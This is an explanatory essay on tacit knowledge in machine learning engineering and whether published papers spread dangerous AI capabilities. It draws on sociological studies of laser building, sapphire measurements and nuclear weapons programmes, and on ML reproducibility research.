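# Tacit knowledge in machine learning engineering and the hazard of published papers

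## What does it take to turn a paper into a trained model?

A research paper on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, never contains everything a reader would need to build the model. Its authors keep some details secret and leave out others because nobody thought to write them down. The rest is practical judgement that engineers learn by working beside other engineers, which sociologists of science call tacit knowledge. The amount of tacit knowledge required affects whether others can reproduce a published method, so it matters to anyone worried about the spread of dangerous AI capabilities.

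### The vocabulary of training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It treats a text as a row of tokens, which are units such as a word or part of a word, and estimates each token from the ones before it. BigScience Workshop (2024), in *BLOOM*, gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. BLOOM, which hundreds of researchers built in the open, has 176 billion of them. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

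The loss is a single number for how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The training program moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

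The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose rather than one the program learns. In practice the program also keeps running averages of past gradients, which make up most of what engineers call the optimizer state.

One training step has a forward pass (predict), a backward pass (compute the gradient) and an update. Only the update changes the weights and the optimizer state. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that a program can therefore safely copy both to storage during the forward and backward passes. This saved copy is called a checkpoint. After a crash, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. If they find that the run went wrong earlier, they go back to an older one or restart training from the beginning.

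A small experiment in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) shows how much one setting can matter. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, trained the same one-billion-parameter model four times and changed only the learning rate. At 0.05 the loss rose sharply almost at once and never came back down, which engineers call loss divergence. At 0.0001 training was stable but slow. Rates of 0.0005 and 0.005 did about equally well, though one is ten times the other. For the company's real model, SmolLM3, 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in short tests, but the team chose 0.0002 because it judged the higher rate riskier over a long run.

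Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so its training run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

### From raw text to a finished model

The work begins with data. BigScience Workshop assembled 498 datasets, totaling 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Newer models use far more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code. The team started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and made a training mix of about 6 trillion from it. They removed duplicates across the whole pool, converted academic PDFs to plain text, and worked out how often to repeat the better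 documents.

Choosing the proportions of different kinds of training text is hard, and published advice does not always work for a new model. Hugging Face tested a recommendation from the literature that a quarter of the training text should be computer code. The model's scores on English benchmarks dropped markedly, and the team settled on a tenth.

The team next chooses the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation inside the model, and the hyperparameters. A newcomer can take much of this from earlier models. Nearly every current language model is a variant of the transformer, a design from 2017, and teams seldom start from scratch. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and that the first Qwen models started from Meta's Llama.

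Teams then test each change in small training runs, called ablations, before they commit to it. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred while developing SmolLM3, and each usually took a day and a half on eight chips. The main run used 276,480 chip-hours, and ablations and debugging used another 161,280. A reader who budgets only for the run in the paper therefore leaves out more than a third of the compute. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help at full size.

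Pre-training, the long run in which the model learns to predict text, takes most of the compute. SmolLM3 trained on 384 chips for nearly a month, and the team had to start over after the first trillion tokens. The loss had been falling smoothly, but tests on the checkpoints showed the model doing worse than its predecessor had at the same point, even though the predecessor was little more than half the size. The team suspected the code that split the model's weights between two chips, one of the few things they had not tested separately. That code gave both chips the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started out with correlated values, and fixing it took only a few lines. The team had noticed the problem by comparing the model with its predecessor's checkpoints, which an outsider working from a paper would have only if the authors had released them.

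A pre-trained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Many developers now add a midtraining phase, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and the final adaptation, usually on more specialised text such as code and mathematics. Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of a small Tamil model, explains that the one technical difference from pre-training is that the program computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users say. The Agaram developers restarted this stage from the pre-trained model twice before they had a version to release. In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of answers, one better than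 the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Ettinger and colleagues give a timetable for their 32-billion-parameter model:

| Stage | Hardware and time |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, 5.5 trillion tokens | 512 chips for about 9.5 days, then 1,024 chips for 35 days |
| Midtraining | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens on 512 chips each, about 1.5 days |
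| Training on long documents | 1,024 chips, about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | four learning rates in parallel on 256 chips each, about 2 days with testing |
| Preference tuning | 64 chips per run, spread over several days because the cluster was unstable |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5 days, at least one of them lost to instability |

The whole process took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. These figures cover applying a finished recipe, which the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, but not the research behind it. The team had no theory good enough to predict the right settings for post-training, so they ran each stage several times and kept the best result.

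Evaluation, the testing of the model on sets of questions and tasks, goes on throughout, because every other choice depends on it. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Hugging Face observes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages simply because Wikipedia is easier to predict. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and code benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues instead measured how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, which improves well before the model begins to get answers right. Some faults show up only in conversation. Hugging Face's staff found by chatting with a version of SmolLM3 that their data-processing code had deleted every system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, from the training examples.

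### What can leave the laboratory

Once a laboratory has trained a model, four kinds of thing can get out: the paper, the code, the weights and the people.

A paper contains the idea, the main design choices, some of the settings and the results. How much else it contains varies a lot. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documentation of 41 model releases for 24 items of information about pre-training, and the average release documented 8.9 of them. Among releases that included the weights but little of the data or training code, none documented more than ten.

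Code contains settings and mistakes that the paper leaves out. The shared random seed in SmolLM3 is the sort of detail that exists only in code. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. Success rates fell considerably when the agents had no code, and the best agent then reproduced the claims of 15% of the papers. Even complete code depends on earlier artifacts, such as datasets and other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced one version of Olmo 3 back to 409 of them. A few developers also release a training log, which records failures and repairs that neither the paper nor the code preserves. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the release of one for a model with 175 billion parameters.

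The weights are the finished product of training. Someone who has them can run the model and train it further without knowing how to make one, but cannot read the training data or the method directly from them.

When people leave a team, they take with them what they learned from runs that went wrong. Hugging Face calls training language models a learning-by-doing discipline and says teams improve mainly by training often. It also thinks two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. If that is right, very few people are needed to hold the know-how for at least this stage. The BLOOM project, by contrast, had 30 working groups, though many of them worked on law, ethics and data rather than the training run.

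### How much danger does a paper add?

The usual term for this worry, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. He wrote that this may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, since "the details can be figured out". Merely demonstrating that something is possible can also make others more likely to try to repeat it and succeed.

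How much a paper helps depends on how well-prepared the reader is. This help is called uplift, meaning how much more likely an actor is to succeed with the information than without it, or how much sooner. A group with no chips gets almost no uplift from a paper on pre-training, however detailed. A rival laboratory that would have found the same trick by itself next month gains a month. The largest uplift goes to actors who have nearly everything except what the paper supplies, and for a language model it is not obvious what that missing piece is.

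One simple view is that publishing a paper is the dangerous act, so caution has to come before it, even though the paper holds only part of what a team needs. On this view a paper is like a recipe, which leaves out things that a competent cook can fill in. Much in the making of a model supports this. Teams do build on each other's published designs, and Hugging Face reports that performance stays stable across a wide range of hyperparameters, so a reader can often guess a missing value badly without hurting the model. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) lists places where a reader can recover decisions that a paper omits: the code of related papers, the behaviour of the program when it runs, and the common habits of the field.

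The other answer is that papers are advertisements. This view goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout. Buckheit and Donoho summarized it in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), writing that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship is the complete software and the instructions that produced the figures. They told of a researcher who asked an author for the settings behind a striking picture. The author had forgotten them, had failed to find them again, and had thought it best to stay vague (the story combines two real incidents). Buckheit and Donoho believed that publishing the software would solve this problem, so the knowledge they found missing from papers was knowledge that people could write down. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) goes further, arguing that turning research into a tidy narrative erases the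 dead ends and failures, and that some tricks and configuration choices are not documented anywhere and reach others only through direct contact or laborious reverse-engineering. On this view, a paper reveals little more than that something works, and a laboratory that wants to contain a capability should watch its code and its staff.

The two answers imply different outcomes for an outsider who has money, chips and competent programmers but only the paper to go on. If papers are recipes, the outsider should match the published model in little more time than the training run takes. If they are advertisements, the outsider should repeat many of the original team's failures and take nearly as long as that team did.

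## What is tacit knowledge, and what is the evidence that it matters?

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot explain how they stay upright, and parents teach their children by showing them and letting them practise.

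Polanyi believed that scientific research depends on such skills. He also had political reasons for wanting this to be true, as Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Polanyi had emigrated to Britain, thought that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia had endangered the freedom of science, and opposed British scientists who wanted the state to plan research. If scientific knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, only working scientists could manage science.

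The evidence came later, from sociologists who studied laboratories trying to copy each other's work. The most influential of them is Harry Collins, whose *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or written instructions. This broad definition includes things that somebody could have written down but didn't.

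### The TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser. The laboratory had first run one in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. The laser was not large, and it cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether one worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

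Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the laser's spread from Canada to Britain. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. He found the British laboratories by asking each one to name others. To check that he had not missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. None of these checks found another laboratory.

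Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped between laboratories, someone had gone to work at the source laboratory for a while. Many laboratories failed after one visit and had to go back or phone for more help. Everyone who passed on the skill had built a working laser. Two interviewees described trying to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

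Secrecy explains some of this. The early articles were mostly meant to establish who had been first, and a scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories that competed for grants and prestige rarely refused a visit, but some answered only the questions that visitors thought to ask.

In other cases the people with working lasers did not know what made them work. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a very short pulse of current, which comes from a large, heavy capacitor. A circuit diagram shows a line between the capacitor and the top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Builders who had only the diagram put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A longer wire has more inductance, which is resistance to sudden changes in current, and too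 much inductance stopped the laser from working. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory copied the complicated metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Few people understood that the inductance of the wire mattered, so the articles did not warn about it.

Written instructions could also be too strict. One version of the laser needed electrodes with a special curved shape. The laboratory that developed this version supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked well. Collins estimated that the first British laboratory could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking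 to its neighbours.

A later, more detailed article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but when an American university laboratory set out to build the laser from it, its staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

### The quality factor of sapphire

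Collins's second case is the measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A struck crystal rings like a bell, and its Q indicates how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because such mirrors add less noise. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University, under Vladimir Braginsky, had reported values for sapphire as high as 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

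The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber and sets it vibrating with an electric field. They then switch the field off and use a laser to measure how fast the vibration fades. Energy can leak through the thread, its clamp and the remaining air. Each leak lowers the measured Q below the true one, so a careless experiment gives a low number rather than an obvious failure.

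In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not measure a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks on a crystal Checkhov left behind, tried twenty ways of suspending it, and got no higher than 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian results, because they had seen how carefully he worked. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and after a week they measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on using Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

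The Glasgow physicists had learned several things from watching Checkhov:

- He used a much shorter thread than they did, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy.
- He used fine Chinese silk where they had used steel piano wire.
- He pumped air out of the chamber for about half as long, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. This let him do more runs.
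- He greased the thread, sometimes by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found that this worked only for people with the right kind of skin, and their notebook recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".
- He was more patient. The Glasgow group had been inclined to accept a value once several runs in a morning agreed on it, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

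Some of this was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have assumed the drawing was not to scale. The Glasgow physicists had even been using a different kind of grease. They lacked a sense of which details mattered and how much trouble to take over them.

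### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people pick up through personal contact. His classification came long after the laser study, but the laser examples fit it well.

| Kind | Why it is missing from the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author wants to keep it secret, or the journal has no room for it | Tricks that laser builders did not mention unless a visitor asked |
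| Mismatched salience | The author does not realise that the reader needs to know, and the reader does not know what to ask | The very short thread in the Moscow experiments |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but showing someone can | How much grease on the thread is enough |
| Unrecognised | The author does it without realising that it matters | The short wire between the capacitor and the electrode |
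| Uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | Speaking grammatically in one's native language |

These kinds overlap, and Collins thought that the greasing belonged to three of them. The fourth kind can go unnoticed for a very long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the example of Stradivari's violin varnish. Stradivari passed the varnish on to his apprentices, but researchers had only just recognised the importance of its properties when Collins wrote.

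In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins reduced the list to three kinds, according to what prevents people from writing the knowledge down. Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten because people keep secrets, misjudge what others know, or have not noticed what they are doing. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Physicists can write down the mechanics of balancing a bicycle, but a rider cannot use the equations to stay upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it only by living there. Riding through traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to know how local drivers expect cyclists to behave.

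Most of what the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists lacked was relational tacit knowledge. Collins found no sign that the Russians had passed on any uncognisable knowledge, since both groups had been trained in the same kind of physics. An author could have written "keep this wire short" once somebody knew its length mattered. The two best-known studies of tacit knowledge are therefore mainly about things people had not yet written down, and much less about things nobody could write down.

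Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine:

1. People meet and talk, and what was obvious to only one of them becomes obvious to both. This works for concealed and ostensive knowledge and for mismatched salience.
2. Scientists come to understand the procedure better and notice what they had been doing without realising it. They can then write it down.
3. The skill spreads from person to person until most people in the field have it, even though nobody has put it into words.
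4. Somebody builds a machine or a kit that does the difficult part, as packaged software now does for parts of model training.

Dennis gives the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, as an example of the fourth. At first, it worked in many laboratories only if they had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and a new user only has to learn to operate the machine.

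### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

Knowledge that exists only in people can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, based on work they had published in 1995. They argued that if everyone stopped designing and making these weapons for about two generations, the practical skill might vanish. The physics would remain in libraries, but anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent them to some extent.

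Their first piece of evidence is that the original physicists badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for a few dozen scientists and assistants. Less than three years later its technical staff was about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems nobody had expected to be hard.

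MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still relied on judgement, which newcomers learned by working with experienced colleagues. One said a new designer took five years to become useful. Another had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up.

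The third piece of evidence is how long each country took:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Included people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | no | no |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | no | yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | yes | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | no | no |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | no | no |

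The Soviet and British programmes are the most informative. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it, but still had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments, and took slightly longer than the Americans had. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to write a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding that work. Britain still took five years and ended up with a different design. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan a complete, successfully tested design, and Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it.

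MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise many of the good objections to this argument. Almost all these programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, an enormous industrial task, so the dates do not show how long the design work took. The knowledge the physicists lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. Some designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave them a reason to say that computer programs could not replace experience, although colleagues who supported a ban agreed with them on this. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire without a teacher. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three did so faster than it had.

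In one case, obtaining nuclear material was not an obstacle. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, which could draw on the national supply and had full access to the written records of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, but Livermore was deliberately trying something new, so the failures are weak evidence of how useful the records would have been to someone who wanted to follow them.

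MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a country starting again would have advantages the Americans lacked. Some of the necessary skills survive in other industries, such as nuclear power. A group that wanted only a crude weapon might not need everything learned in the large national programmes. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, they say that South Africa took such short cuts to some extent.

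The strongest conclusion the evidence supports is probably Dennis's, that a country without the tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme. The original thesis still has some influence. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in an account of how to make disarmament hard to reverse.

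### Knowing that it can be done

Later programmes also had the advantage of knowing that the task was possible. The Soviet Union had only a modest research project until 1945, when the American bombs showed that a large one could succeed. The British test of 1952 helped persuade the French that such a programme was not only for superpowers. The Soviet team also knew which methods had worked, so it could pursue fewer alternatives at once.

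A physicist told Collins much the same about the helium–neon laser, which his laboratory regularly built for staff projects. Lining it up took so much patience that he wondered how the inventor had ever got it to work. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said. Someone who is sure a result is real will keep trying after failures that would make a doubter give up. This illustrates Bostrom's point that merely demonstrating a result can help others repeat it, and even the vaguest announcement helps in this way.

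It also helps to know how hard the task is. Someone who thought people learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would conclude after a few falls that bicycles do not work. Collins therefore suggested that scientists report how long a result took them. In his made-up example, a team writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Such a report would take only a few lines and tell readers how long to keep trying.

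### How much the failures prove

Collins showed that the articles on the TEA laser were not enough for the people he interviewed to build a working one, but not that the articles were useless. To show that, he would have had to compare laboratories that had read them with laboratories that had not, and every laboratory in his study had heard about the laser. Most British scientists first learned that it worked from a short item in *New Scientist*, which contained almost no technical detail but was enough to start several projects.

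His study also cannot show that contact was necessary. Laboratories that could telephone an expert had little reason to spend another year struggling with the articles, so nobody knows how many would eventually have succeeded from the articles alone. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything about it, and two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. In the sapphire case, personal contact clearly helped the Glasgow group. But in July 1999, only a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

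Collins also said that the field he had chosen suited his argument unusually well. The TEA laser was new, so scientists had not learned the relevant skills as students, and many of those skills involved physical objects that he could see. An established field where researchers share their methods openly would probably have less tacit knowledge.

*Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 Dutch projects that set out to repeat well-known studies, mostly in psychology. Many of the researchers expected to follow the original instructions step by step but found them vague or incomplete, and many had to ask the original authors what they had done. One researcher, who was repeating an analysis of scanner data, said that the original paper was good but that her team could not have repeated the analysis at all without talking to its authors. The missing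 details concerned data processing, where one might expect a written description to be enough.

Some skills still passed from person to person. A research assistant who had to put participants under stress learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor. Another had to practise with an eye-tracking device until she had a feel for it. A laboratory manager who worked on replications across several laboratories said that, even with full protocols, he regularly had to ask the people who had written them what they meant, sometimes by video call.

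These exchanges were much easier than the ones Collins had described in the 1970s. The psychologists could often fill a gap by asking the original authors, whereas the laser builders had needed repeated visits. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also found that most arguments about what would count as a successful replication took place before data collection, while the researchers were writing their plans and often showing them to the original authors. All of this depended on the original authors' willingness to answer, which a laboratory trying to copy a competitor's work usually cannot count on.

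## What do machine learning papers leave out?

A typical machine learning paper omits most of what a reader would need to repeat its experiments exactly. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two large AI conferences. Each paper documented only 20–30% of the necessary variables. Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge are useful for sorting these omissions because the reason a detail is missing affects how easily an outsider can recover it.

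### Details withheld on purpose

Concealment is the easiest cause to document, because some developers announce it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) only outlines how the model was made. GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Beyond this, the report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

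OpenAI gave competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons for these omissions. It also said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. A company worried only about competitors would have withheld much the same details, so the omissions alone do not show how much safety mattered.

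In their 2026 check of model releases, Islam and Zaman found that thin documentation is still common. However, a count of missing items does not show which were kept secret and which were overlooked.

### Code that mattered more than the idea

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method from 2017 that developers have used on both simulated robots and language models. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. Large adjustments are risky, because the agent gathered its data under the old policy, and the data may be a poor guide to a very different one. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits each change with an expensive calculation. PPO replaces this with a cheaper one, based on a ratio:

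ρ = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

PPO then maximises the average of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint, so the agent gains nothing by raising a good action's probability further.

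PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and researchers generally credited the clipping. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the paper with OpenAI's code and found nine techniques in the code that the paper barely described or did not mention. They included rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and choosing the starting weights in a particular way. To find out what was responsible for the improvement, the team trained simulated robots to walk or hop with each method, with and without such extras. The average rewards were:

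| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO alone | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO alone | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The extras helped both methods on every task, and usually made more difference than switching from TRPO to PPO. On the humanoid, TRPO did better than PPO when both had the extras. PPO with the extras but no clipping also beat PPO without the extras on all three tasks.

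The formula suggests why clipping does less than one might expect. Each round of updates begins with the new policy equal to the old one, so every ratio ρ is 1 and the clip has no effect on the first step. How far that step moves the policy depends on other settings, such as the learning rate. When Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios during training, they regularly found values outside the clipping range. They studied only a few simulated tasks, and were able to test only four of the nine techniques in every combination.

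This resembles the short wire in the TEA laser, Collins's example of unrecognised knowledge. The programmers knew they had written these lines of code, but apparently didn't know how much of the improvement came from them.

Rebuilding PPO faithfully takes even more detail. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) lists 13 details that apply to every task and 24 that apply only to particular kinds, such as video games. One is a constant in the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. OpenAI's code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The original PPO paper does not mention this constant, and the code does not list it among the settings a user can change. OpenAI's code also gave different results as its maintainers revised it, so anyone who wanted to copy it first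 had to find out which version to copy. On the video game Breakout, the original paper reported a score of about 275, a later official version scored 114, and the last version scored 409.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on training language models to write summaries that people prefer, and describes the implementation choices that made the reproduction work.

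### Improvements that stay in one codebase

A team's own codebase is a likely source of mismatched salience, because everyone on the team uses the same code and may not realise that a reader needs it described.

For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 variants of the transformer in one Google codebase and compared them with an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters. The original papers had reported gains, but most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement there. The ones that helped were mostly minor, such as a different activation function (a simple operation applied inside each layer), or made the model bigger or slower. Several other helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase.

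This last group suggests that some changes work only alongside features of the original program that their inventors took for granted. Narang and colleagues considered other explanations. They might have programmed the changes wrongly, so they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Each change might also have needed its own hyperparameters. The team tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.

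The inventors' replies complicate the idea of mismatched salience. If they looked at the new code and found nothing missing, any missing ingredient was probably one they did not know about either. It may also be that nothing was missing, and that the original gains came from chance or from comparison with a badly tuned model.

More recent changes have fared little better. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 of them on a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the paper counts 20, including the unmodified model). They trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to measure how much its benchmark scores varied by chance. Six changes scored above the range of chance variation, seven fell within it and six scored below. When the team corrected for having run so many tests, only two improvements remained.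 One of the two failed at 3 billion parameters, where the loss diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts. The team used the same general training settings throughout, so better tuning might have made some of the changes work. But a reader who has only the published papers does not know what that tuning would be and has to run experiments to find out.

### Work on data

Preparing training data involves many small decisions about particular material, which makes it harder to describe than a model's architecture. *Unlocking the Tacit Knowledge of Data Work in Machine Learning* (2023) reports on interviews with 19 practitioners about know-how that is difficult to pass on. It notes that teams use most data workflows only once and can hardly transfer them to another project. The interviews produced three themes: the right treatment of data depends on the situation, the people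 doing the work are inseparable from the data, and they have to understand the model to build data for it. This know-how is close to Collins's ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing each other examples. Interviews can establish that practitioners believe they rely on such judgement, but not how much worse a model would be without it.

There is some evidence that poor data documentation makes papers harder to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers and recorded every problem they met. For five papers, the dataset online did not match the one the paper described. Four papers did not explain how their authors had split the data into training and test sets. The team failed to reproduce any of these papers. Missing hyperparameters did less harm, and the team at least partly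 reproduced about two thirds of the papers with that problem. The sample is tiny, but most of the missing information about data was ordinary, such as a dataset's version number, which an author could have supplied in one line.

### How often can readers reproduce a paper?

Omissions matter less if a competent reader can fill them in. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. Raff generally counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met this standard. One of them took four and a half years of intermittent work. Raff and the survey of 400 papers used different samples, but together they suggest that an experienced reader can often reproduce a paper that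 gives only a small fraction of the details by making standard choices for the rest.

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were related to success:

- Readability had the strongest relationship. Raff measured it by how many readings it took to write a complete implementation, and every paper that needed only one reading was reproducible.
- Papers that specified their hyperparameters did better, as did papers with more tables and fewer equations per page.
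- Papers that focused on experiments did better than papers that focused on theory.
- Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computer cluster, despite having access to one.

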